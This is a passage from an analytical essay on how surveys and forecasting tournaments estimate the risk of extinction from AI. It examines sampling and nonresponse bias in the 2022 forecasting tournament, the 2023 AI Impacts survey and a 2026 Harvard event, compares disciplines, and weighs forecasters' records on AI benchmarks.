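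For scientists outside machine learning, most of the damage probably happens in the first two stages, before anyone has answered a question.

| | XPT experts (2022) | AI Impacts survey (2023) | Harvard event (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who could take part | People who heard from the organisers or saw an advertisement | Authors at six AI publication venues | People who came to a talk on extinction from AI |
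| Topic they knew of beforehand | Existential risk | "The future of AI progress" | Extinction from AI |
| Who answered | 80, chosen from hundreds of applicants | 2,778, or 15% | 129 of about 180 |
| Who stayed | 39 | About 95% of those who began | 89 |

### How the tournament found its experts

The XPT's organisers had no list of biosecurity or nuclear specialists to sample at random. They contacted university departments, research labs and organisations working on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. They wanted people who had studied existential risk, formally or informally, and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. Hundreds applied, and the organisers offered places to those they judged most expert.

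A virologist who found talk of human extinction silly had little reason to apply. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. The movement aims to use resources for the greatest possible benefit and increasingly treats AI as an existential threat. In the same self-reported survey, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk.

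If all 80 experts answered that survey, the 44% who spend five working weeks a year on existential risk are about 35 people. Even if they include all 15 experts who specialised in long-run risks to humanity, as one would expect, they also include 20 of the other 65, or 31%. That share is probably much higher than in an ordinary microbiology department.

Beneath a post that Bridget Williams wrote with the institute, a reader asked whether its biorisk experts were unusually worried. The institute replied that they were probably more concerned about catastrophic risks than people at the Global Health Security Conference would be. It changed the post's description of the group from "may not be" representative to "is unlikely to be", and added that it didn't know what a proper sampling frame for the field would look like. Many of the group were also early in their careers. Williams counts 14 biorisk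 experts, including eight graduate students and one professor, while the tournament's main report counts 12 experts.

There are doubts about the AI experts too. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the participants he dealt with. But he met only a small fraction of the 169 participants, and the institute says its sample included well-published AI researchers from leading labs, so they may have been on other teams.

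The nuclear specialists' estimate of extinction from AI is a poor guide to what other nuclear specialists think, because the group was recruited partly through its interest in extinction. This doesn't make the experts' forecasts wrong, and people who spend 200 hours a year on a danger may understand it better than colleagues who have never looked into it.

### Half of the experts left

Of the 80 experts, 39 completed all four stages of the tournament, as did 72 of the 89 superforecasters, so 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. These counts come from the 2025 journal version of the study as quoted in *Deep Analysis*, an unverified AI-written comparison of the study's two versions. They are consistent with the dropout rates that a reader gave beneath the institute's announcement.

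Dropouts affect the AI results less than they might have, because most of them left forecasts that were still counted, though these were less considered. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 includes 88 forecasts, but only 72 superforecasters finished, so at least 16 of those forecasts came from people who left early. The institute presumably treated experts the same way, since the AI experts' median includes 29 of the 32 people in that group.

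The loss was more serious for the pathogen questions, because the organisers asked them in separate surveys before and after the tournament. Fourteen biorisk experts answered the first survey and seven answered the second, while the number of superforecasters fell from 89 to 73. The biorisk experts' final median for extinction from pathogens, 1.01%, therefore comes from only seven people. Williams reports that the changes she describes between the two surveys also appear among the people who answered both, so departures don't explain them. That check can't show how the seven experts who left would have answered the second survey.

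One reader of the announcement suspects that the dropout rate reflects a deeper selection effect. The reader argues that entering a forecasting tournament fits how superforecasters see themselves but is a strange thing for a working scientist to do, so the scientists who agree may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity. The reader proposed recruiting a third group of university staff and doctoral students who don't work on existential risk, and predicted that those who agreed to take part would also give high estimates. Nobody seems to have run this test, so the theory remains a guess. Participants' own accounts suggest more ordinary reasons for losing interest. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and then often waited more than a week for comments from teammates.

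Two independent reviewers assessed the tournament's report in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). According to *Deep Analysis*, the issues raised in the evaluation included whether the choice of experts was reasonable, whether the organisers had adequately considered bias from dropouts, and whether seeing earlier forecasts had influenced participants to give similar ones. The same comparison reports that the organisers gave no written response and that the journal version discusses dropouts more briefly than the original did. The journal version comes closer to addressing the influence of earlier forecasts, acknowledging that more anonymity might have helped because people find it hard to abandon a position they have taken in public.

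### One in seven machine learning researchers

AI Impacts had a much easier sampling frame, because conferences and journals publish their authors' names. For the 2023 round it wrote to every author it could reach, around 20,000 people, and 15% responded. That is an ordinary rate. An analysis of 199 surveys, which AI Impacts cites, found a median response rate of 26%, with about 10% expected for invitation lists of this size. Another recent survey of AI researchers had a 4% response rate.

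The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid participants $50 and sent several reminders. In 2022, the response rate was 8–9% after the first emails, and repeated reminders raised it to about 17%. AI Impacts also tried different logos that year, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. The logos made no systematic difference to the response rate, although AI Impacts says this was not a careful experiment.

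Almost everyone who started the survey finished it. AI Impacts calculated how much the median could change in the worst case, where the least worried 5% of people left before the end and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

The 85% who never began the survey are a harder problem. AI Impacts looked up public details about many of them and found that women took part at about 66% of the average rate. Women also tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they are only about a tenth of the researchers, so their lower participation can't have changed the results much. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates took part at 84% of the average rate and gave higher risk estimates, so their lower participation made the results look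 slightly too optimistic. Respondents who had given the subject little thought also had a median of 5%, which eases the worry that enthusiasts skewed the results. This is much weaker evidence about the effect of sceptics who refused to take part.

### People who refused

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the survey's questions and declined to take part because many took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some assumed that high-level machine intelligence will arrive, which not every researcher believes. He would have preferred a careful analysis of each risk.

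If researchers who think the danger is negligible refuse for this reason, the remaining answers will overstate researchers' concern. But a refusal doesn't always mean low concern. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics specialist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that the survey attracts junior people who get less email, and she criticised the sampling frame for leaving out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam objected to the "baseless speculation about human extinction" and regretted taking part, but his answers are in the data.

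AI Impacts replies that few people can have refused as Dietterich did. Around 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any. In 2023 that would be roughly 500 people, compared with some 17,000 who never looked at the questions. People could see only three pages before having to answer something, and only the third mentions extinction. This reply is weaker for people who already know the survey. Dietterich said the questions were slanted "as in previous years", and anyone who remembers an earlier round can refuse on seeing the invitation, however neutral it is.

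In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who declined its survey to explain why through a link. Only twelve did, and two of them said that one of their reasons was to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. AI Impacts takes this as a hint that about 10% of nonrespondents might stay away because of their opinions, though it thinks the true figure is lower.

Suppose the 10% is right, all of these people put the risk at zero, and the other nonrespondents would have answered as the respondents did. The refusers would be 8.5% of the researchers invited (0.10 × 85%). The median for everyone invited would be the (50 − 8.5) / 91.5 = 45th percentile of the answers received, which in 2023 was still 5%. The mean would fall from 16.2% to 14.8%.

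The 10% median from the December 2024 round is less robust than the older 5% figure, because it would change under the same test. In that round, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. With a similar response rate and the same refusers, the true share would be 0.915 × 51% = 47%, and the median would drop below 10%.

### How far nonresponse can move a result

Let *r* be the share of invited people who respond, *R* the average answer among them, and *N* the average that the others would have given. The true average is *rR* + (1 − *r*)*N*, but the survey can report only *R*. The error is therefore

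*R* − [*rR* + (1 − *r*)*N*] = (1 − *r*)(*R* − *N*)

or the nonresponse share times the difference between responders and nonresponders. If 15% respond and 50% of them put the risk at 10% or more, while only 40% of the others would have done so, the survey overstates the share by 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 points. Doubling the response rate to 30% would reduce the error only to 7 points if the difference stayed the same. With no difference between the groups there would be no error at all, even at a response rate of 1%.

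Nobody knows *N*, so without assumptions about it, one can only calculate the lowest and highest possible values of the true share. If 15% of the people invited respond and half of them agree with a claim, then 7.5% of those invited certainly agree. The true share could be anywhere from 7.5%, if the other 85% all disagree, to 92.5%, if they all agree.

The range is always as wide as the nonresponse share. Chance error for 2,778 random respondents would be about two percentage points either way. Ten times as many respondents would reduce that error, but at the same response rate the range would still be 85 points wide. The uncertainty is even greater for a median, because when fewer than half of the people surveyed respond, the true median could be anything from 0% to 100%.

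The table applies this to several surveys, assuming in each case that half of the respondents agreed with some claim.

| Survey | Share who responded | True share among those invited or present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economists and other experts on AI's economic effects (2026) | 3% | 1.5% to 98.5% |
| International relations scholars (2024) | 7.5% | 4% to 96% |
| Machine learning researchers (2023) | 15% | 7.5% to 92.5% |
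| European Research Council grantees (2023) | 29% | 14.5% to 85.5% |
| National security practitioners (2026) | 32% | 16% to 84% |
| Harvard audience (2026), answering before and after the talk | 49% | 25% to 75% |

The extremes are unrealistic, since nobody thinks that all the researchers who ignored an email hold the same opinion. It is more useful to ask how much the response rates of worried and other researchers would have to differ to produce a misleading result. Suppose half of the respondents are highly worried, but only a quarter of the profession is. If the overall response rate was 15%, the worried researchers must have responded at three times the rate of the others, 30% compared with 10%, because 0.25 × 30% and 0.75 × 10% both come to 7.5%.

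With a neutral invitation and a $50 payment, a threefold difference seems unlikely. Even the large gender difference that AI Impacts found was about 1.5-fold. A threefold or far larger difference is easy to believe when an advertisement asks for people who have studied existential risk.

### The audience at Harvard

The Harvard audience has the highest response rate in the table but is the worst guide to what other people believe, because its members had chosen to spend an evening at a talk about Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at the event, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, moderated it. They wrote the study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, together, so they were measuring the effect of their own event.

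Before the talk, the median answer of the 89 people who completed both surveys was in the 40–60% range, or about 50%, while the machine learning researchers' median was 5%. Kestin and Soares are open about the other differences between the two surveys:

- They told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who expects governments to step in would give a higher number under that assumption.
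- They offered seven ranges instead of an empty box. The researchers' median of exactly 5% would have fallen into the range 5–20%, which the study codes as 12.5%. The range 40–60% carried the label "roughly a coin flip", which may have attracted people who had no idea.
- They asked in March 2026, more than two years after the researchers answered, and AI had become far more capable in between.
- The audience consisted largely of people from other walks of life. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers, and another 23 worked in a scientific field outside academia.

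A second question on the same form gives a clearer idea of the effect of self-selection, because it used the exact words of the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. Of the 89, 93% agreed with the statement before the talk, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The wording can't explain the gap, though the two or three years between the surveys might explain some of it. The undergraduates were also a different kind of group, mostly younger than the people at the talk.

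Of the 129 people who answered before the talk, 40 did not complete a matching survey afterwards. Among the 89 who did, the median rose to about 70%, and 29 people (33%) moved to a higher range. That share would be 22% if none of the other 40 had moved up, and 53% if all of them had. Anyone who found the argument weak and left early would be among those 40. Those who stayed had also just spent an hour hearing that AI could kill everyone, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have felt pressure to give a higher answer, even anonymously.

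### What organisers can repair

Weighting corrects for groups that responded at different rates, if the organisers know how large each group is in the profession. If women are 10% of researchers but 6.6% of respondents, each woman's answer should count about one and a half times (10 / 6.6). If 30% of the women and 45% of the men put the risk at 10% or more, weighting would lower the overall figure from 44.0% to 43.5%. It would not correct for worried women being more willing to respond than unworried women, because it treats the women who answered as typical of those who didn't.

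The XPT asked its experts whether they had attended an effective altruism meetup, so it could in principle have weighted them by their answers. Doing so would have required knowing what share of all biosecurity or nuclear specialists attend such meetups, and there is no obvious source for that number.

Payment brings in people who don't care about the topic, and a survey of opinion needs them. How well payment works depends on what else people could do with their time. Fifty dollars for 15 minutes probably means more to a doctoral student than to a senior researcher, so it may worsen the bias towards junior people that Mitchell suspects. The XPT offered between $2,000 and $10,000 but lost half of its experts, and the 2026 study of economists also paid well but had a response rate of only 3%.

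A neutral invitation keeps people from deciding whether to take part based on their views on extinction, but only if they don't recognise the survey. This approach suits a fifteen-minute questionnaire, but organisers can't ask a nuclear specialist to join a four-month tournament without telling her what it is about.

Of these methods, only following up nonresponders gives direct evidence about *N*. Suppose 15% respond to a survey and half of them agree with a claim. The organisers then telephone 200 randomly chosen nonresponders and offer them $500 each. If 160 answer and 30% of those agree, the people still unaccounted for represent 17% of the profession (0.85 × 20%) instead of 85%. The true share who agree is between about 28% and 45%, allowing for sampling error in the small follow-up. AI Impacts says it could do more of this, for example by paying some people much more than $50 and estimating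 the effect.

Most biologists, physicists and economists have never been on the contact list for a survey about extinction from AI, so follow-up cannot reach them. Such a list would not be hard to build, because virology and physics journals print their authors' names just as AI conferences do. Paying 200 randomly chosen virologists $500 each would cost $100,000, about what AI Impacts says it spends paying some 2,000 machine learning researchers.

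## Does concern fall with distance from machine learning?

Surveys that gave several groups the same questionnaire don't show that concern about an AI catastrophe falls steadily with distance from machine learning, though many people assume it does. In 2012 and 2013, theorists of AI gave a higher probability of disaster than the most-cited technical researchers, which is the opposite of that pattern. Among Harvard undergraduates in 2024, those who had taken a class on AI were more likely to call extinction risk a global priority, which fits it. Concern could still be lower among biologists or physicists, but nobody seems to have asked enough of them the same question as machine learning researchers at the same time to tell.

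### What the claim assumes

Anyone who makes the claim usually has to compare separate surveys. In 2023, at least 38% of machine learning researchers gave a 10% chance or more to outcomes as bad as extinction, while in 2017 only two of 50 Nobel laureates named AI as the biggest threat to humankind. A gap like this shows that distance lowers concern only if three premises are true:

1. The groups answered the same question.
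2. They answered at about the same time.
3. They differ mainly in their field, and not in age, country or interest in the subject.

The comparison with the laureates fails because they answered a different question, answered it six years earlier, and are an unusual group of scientists.

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, everyone answered the same question in the same months. The nuclear specialists' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI appears to have matched the AI experts' 3%, but the organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. The LEAP panel comes closer to satisfying all three premises, but Murphy and colleagues compared its professions on AI's progress and adoption, not on catastrophe.

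The third premise is hard to satisfy even within machine learning. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave a median of 10% for extinction or something similarly bad, compared with 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe. Round-number answers may exaggerate that gap. But if the physicists in a future survey had mostly studied in Asia and the chemists in Europe, readers could easily mistake a difference between regions for one between physics and chemistry.

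### Theorists and technical researchers in 2012 and 2013

Over about seven months, one survey asked several groups about existential catastrophe. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point. They defined this as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a lower bar than the one AI Impacts later used. Respondents then divided a total probability of 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

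| Group | Replies | Existential catastrophe (mean) | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence (median) | Superintelligence within 30 years of it (median) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% | 2048 | 60% |
| People at two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% | 2040 | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 6% | 2050 | 55% |
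| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% | 2050 | 50% |

Weighted by number of replies, the average risk estimate was about 22% for the two conference groups and 7% for the Greek researchers and most-cited authors combined. Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. Most people at the philosophy conference did no technical work, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily, but they still rated the risk more than twice as high as the leading technical researchers did.

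However, the "theoretical" label fits the most worried group badly. The vast majority of people at the general intelligence conferences did technical work. They differed from other AI researchers in their commitment to building machines with general intelligence. They also thought extreme outcomes, both good and bad, were more likely. They gave a 28% chance to an extremely good outcome and 24% to an extremely bad one, a total of 52%, compared with a combined 28% among the most-cited authors. I read the survey as evidence that people who take general AI seriously expect larger consequences from it, whether or not they do technical work.

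The gap between the philosophers and the most-cited authors also depends on very few people. Only 29 of the most-cited authors replied, so each one who answered 100% instead of 0% would raise the group's mean by 3.4 percentage points, and three would close the gap. Müller and Bostrom's paper gives no medians for this question.

Müller and Bostrom had also organised or hosted the conferences behind the two more worried groups, whose members were much more likely to reply. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* points out that the least speculative people might have thought the issue stupid and ignored the survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the 2011 philosophy conference, didn't take part, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers, but they compared only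 the dates given, so we don't know how these three people saw the risk.

The survey also recorded each respondent's home discipline:

| Home discipline | Respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Computer science | 107 |
| Philosophy | 20 |
| Psychology or cognitive science | 14 |
| Mathematics or physics | 10 |
| Engineering outside computer science | 6 |
| Biology, physiology or neuroscience | 3 |
| Another discipline | 9 |
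| None | 1 |

The paper doesn't break down the risk estimates by discipline. Müller and Bostrom put the anonymised answers online, so someone could calculate a figure for the 20 philosophers, but three biologists are too few to represent biology. A biologist who attends a conference on machine intelligence is also hardly typical of the profession.

These numbers are dated. When respondents chose the approaches most likely to contribute to high-level machine intelligence, 48% picked cognitive science and 40% picked artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's systems. The survey shows that theorists could be more worried than technical researchers in 2013, but it doesn't show whether they still are.

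### Knowledge, timing and choice of career

Scientists in fields far from machine learning know less than machine learning researchers about how AI systems work, may expect advanced AI at a different date, and chose another career. Any of these differences could affect their estimates of catastrophic risk.

Knowing how AI systems work could lower concern or raise it. Engineers who watch a model fail at simple tasks may find talk of a takeover absurd, but they may be alarmed if they watch it improve every few months. There is some evidence from students that knowledge raises concern. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared 98 students who had taken a computer science class on AI with 175 who hadn't. Those who had were more likely to agree with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, a difference that chance alone would rarely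 produce (p = 0.005). They also tended to expect AI to overtake humans sooner. But students choose their classes, and those who already think AI will change everything are presumably more likely to enrol.

An idea from the sociology of technology, about certainty rather than worry, holds that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than people one step removed, because they see its problems at first hand. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the main paper on the University College London survey, concludes that its results support this idea. The evidence seems thin to me, since the survey covered only AI researchers and the public's answers came from separate British polls.

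In that comparison, the more distant group was more negative about AI. Among the British public, 28% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 9% of the researchers. Much of the gap seems to come from different views of the benefits, since 36% of the public didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. The harms both groups chose most often were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Someone can therefore be more negative about AI than a machine learning researcher without being more afraid of extinction.

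A scientist who thinks advanced AI is centuries away has little reason to fear it now. In the London survey, 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24% disagreed. When asked what one thing worried them most, 5% of those who thought it inevitable mentioned existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

Expected timing can't explain much of the gap between the philosophers and the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Their median dates were only two years apart, and both groups answered the risk question on the assumption that the machines would exist. Expected timing is also a poor reason to think economists would be unworried. In the 2026 study by Karger and colleagues, the median economist and the median AI company employee both forecast economic growth of 2.5% a year, and LEAP's economists expected much the same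 progress as its computer scientists. If expected progress were the main source of concern, economists should be about as concerned as computer scientists.

People may also choose a field because of what they already fear. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* argues that someone who thinks general AI is very far away has less motivation to become an AI safety leader, and that people concerned about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. The same sorting could happen in other fields. A biologist who worries about threats to civilisation may go into biosecurity, while one who doesn't may study mosses. Both are equally far from machine learning, but the biosecurity specialist will probably give a higher estimate of catastrophic risk from AI.

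A person's field may also have more effect on which disaster they fear than on how likely they think disaster is. Astral Codex Ten describes a survey of people working in AI safety and governance, whose median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was about 10%. People in policy gave somewhat more weight to war and misuse, while people in technical work gave somewhat more to AI systems with badly specified goals. The differences appeared to be roughly 10% versus 15%.

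### Familiarity with the arguments

Scientists outside machine learning may worry less because they haven't encountered the arguments for an AI catastrophe. Severin Field tested a version of this idea among AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. About two-thirds of the participants were academics. Few were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship that funded the study.

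Field asked how well participants knew certain AI safety concepts. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that a capable system will tend to seek things such as its own survival whatever its main goal. Another was "scalable oversight", ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. He also asked whether participants agreed with nine statements about AI.

Participants who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks "are generally overstated", but the relationship was weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. If all 111 participants answered both questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to −0.05.

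The gap was larger on the question of switching AI off. Among participants who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. But only 23% of participants, roughly 25 people, were that familiar with the concept, so the 15% represents about four people.

A few safety researchers could account for much of the correlation. Their published averages are all consistent with a group of seven people. They strongly disagreed that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics. Suppose these seven made up 8% of respondents and scored 3.5 on the familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, while everyone else averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 1.2. The correlation across the whole sample would then be about −0.19, even if familiarity and concern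 were unrelated among everyone else.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. His survey can't show this, because it measured familiarity and concern at the same time. One researcher might become worried after reading about instrumental convergence in a course. Another might become worried after seeing a new model, then look up the research. Both would report that they know the concept well and that the risks aren't overstated, so their answers wouldn't show which came first. A sceptic who reads one paper, finds it silly and never opens another would also strengthen the correlation between familiarity and concern.

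The AI Impacts survey has the same limitation. Grace and colleagues report a median of 9% for extinction or similar disempowerment among researchers who had thought a lot about the question, and 5% among those who had thought little about it. When asked about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, both groups gave a median of 5% to an extremely bad outcome, but those who had thought more gave a higher probability to an extremely good one (15%, compared with 10%).

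Field's study included an experiment that could separate cause from effect, in which he randomly assigned participants to read one of four texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology or AI, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't discuss existential risk. None of the warnings had a statistically significant effect on participants' beliefs. This is only weak evidence that learning doesn't change beliefs, because just 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, and five minutes with an excerpt is very little exposure.

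An hour-long talk by a persuasive speaker seems to have had a larger effect. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, nine of the 15 people who said they had previously heard only a little about the arguments raised their estimates of the risk, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Hearing the case can therefore raise a newcomer's estimate, at least for the evening. No comparison group heard a sceptical talk, which might have lowered newcomers' estimates.

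The Harvard audience's estimates also give a reason to doubt that familiarity explains much by itself. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well did not give significantly different estimates from people who barely knew them. Everyone there had chosen to attend, so interest in the subject may have mattered more than knowledge of it.

In Field's survey of experts, the more concerned participants were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts. This is the opposite of what we would expect if concern fell with distance from machine learning.

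### Comparing disciplines directly

A search found no survey published since 2025 that compares academic disciplines on catastrophic AI risk. The closest is the 2023 survey of European grantees, which compared views across broad fields on whether AI would increase the risk of misuse.

The London survey's existing data could provide a rough test. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers how far their job involved AI, and about 200 answered "slightly" and 32 "not at all". The paper compares worries by gender, sector and several attitudes, but not by this measure of distance. At the overall rate of 3.4%, only about eight of these people would have mentioned existential risk, so the test could detect only a large difference.

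A proper comparison would need far more outsiders than any of these surveys has included. Suppose 50% of machine learning researchers and 40% of virologists would put the risk at 10% or more. A survey would need about 385 people from each field to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. At a 15% response rate, it would have to invite nearly 2,600 virologists.

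The same questionnaire should ask when people expect advanced AI and how well they know the arguments about it. If virologists and machine learning researchers who expect advanced AI in the same decade gave similar risk estimates, different expectations about timing would explain the gap between the two groups better than their fields would.

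## What forecasting records say about whose estimates to trust

Forecasting records so far give no reason to trust one group's estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe over another's. In the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The most accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about existential risk than the others.

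### The first 38 results

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, released by the Forecasting Research Institute in September 2025, analyses 38 resolved questions out of 172. The 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress. An earlier count gave the tournament 59 questions, so the institute presumably now counts each date separately.

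The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarizes the main results. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, equivalent to a drop from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. This record is a reason to give the public's estimates less weight, but it gives no basis for choosing between superforecasters and experts.

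The summary compares superforecasters with experts answering questions about their own field. It doesn't report separate scores for biosecurity, nuclear or climate specialists on the AI questions, so we can't tell whether those specialists predicted AI progress any better than the superforecasters did.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three standard tests of AI systems and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

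| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Language models improved quickly at many things at once, so the first four results are closer to a single surprise than to four independent ones. If we count them as one surprise, the evidence favours the AI experts by about 3 to 1. Multiplying the first four ratios would raise that to about 65 to 1, but only independent results can be combined that way.

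The climate results suggest another reason for caution, because both superforecasters and experts expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

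The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts may have done better partly because specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI did progress quickly.

### Forecasts made since 2025

The members of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly expert panel, also appear to have underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 they forecast the best score AI would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was underestimating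 progress substantially.

A reader's comment beneath the post makes the forecasting error look smaller. The test had only 15 problems, so the median forecast of 14% meant about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each but three different problems between them, so by the reader's count GPT-5.2 added only two to what AI systems could already solve. The forecast was still off by four years, because the median expert didn't expect a score of 33% until 2030.

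A less clear-cut example comes from April and May 2026, when the panel forecast results on a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The measure is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. Both medians will prove too low unless progress nearly stops for the rest of the year.

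Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts on this measure. Their median date for AI to complete eight-hour tasks at the same success rate was 2028, and the experts' was 2030.

### Predicting what other people will say

For distant dates, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other groups' answers. The method uses a careful group's median answer as a stand-in for the truth. Forecasters who can't see that median have a reason to work out what the evidence would lead careful people to conclude.

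If the group is wrong, however, people can score well under this method by predicting its mistake. Suppose the organisers had used it for the Mathematical Olympiad question, and two people had guessed that superforecasters would give AI a 2% chance of gold by 2025. They would have earned the same high score even if one privately put the chance at 60% and the other believed the 2% and so was far more wrong about AI.

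According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, not only AI. One interpretation is that good judges see less danger. Another is that people tend to assume others agree with them, which would make worried participants worse at predicting the views of a mostly unworried group.

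The table shows four invented participants who each assume that the group's median equals their own estimate. The actual median is 1%.

| Own estimate, and guess about the group | Error in percentage points | Error as a ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 100 |
| 1% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 49 | 50 |

The four participants are equally good at judging other people. But if a contest scores errors in percentage points, the two most worried participants come last, so low estimates appear to be a sign of skill. If it scores errors as ratios, the least worried participant comes last instead. The link between low estimates and good scores could therefore arise without any difference in judgement.

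Accuracy on the resolved questions is a more direct test, and it shows no such link. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant, between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risks. With at most 169 people and 38 questions, the analysis could have missed a weak relationship but probably not a strong one.

### From underestimated progress to underestimated danger

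People who fear an AI catastrophe can argue from the missed benchmarks as follows:

1. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress between 2022 and 2025.
2. They therefore underestimated how capable AI will become this century.
3. More capable AI makes a catastrophe more likely.
4. Their estimates of catastrophe are therefore too low.

The first premise is true, and the second is plausible, although fast progress on tests might later slow. Most of the dispute is about the third. AI could become better at mathematics without becoming more dangerous if the same progress also produced better safeguards, or if early successes alarmed governments enough that they acted.

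Probability theory shows exactly what the argument needs. Take a superforecaster whose answers in 2022 matched her group's, with a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025. Once AI has won gold, her estimate of catastrophe should become

P(catastrophe | gold) = P(catastrophe) × P(gold | catastrophe) / P(gold)

The unknown term is P(gold | catastrophe), the probability she would have assigned to such early success if she had known AI would eventually cause a catastrophe.

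| P(gold by 2025, given a later catastrophe) | Her new estimate of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.9% |
| 2.3% | 2.13% |
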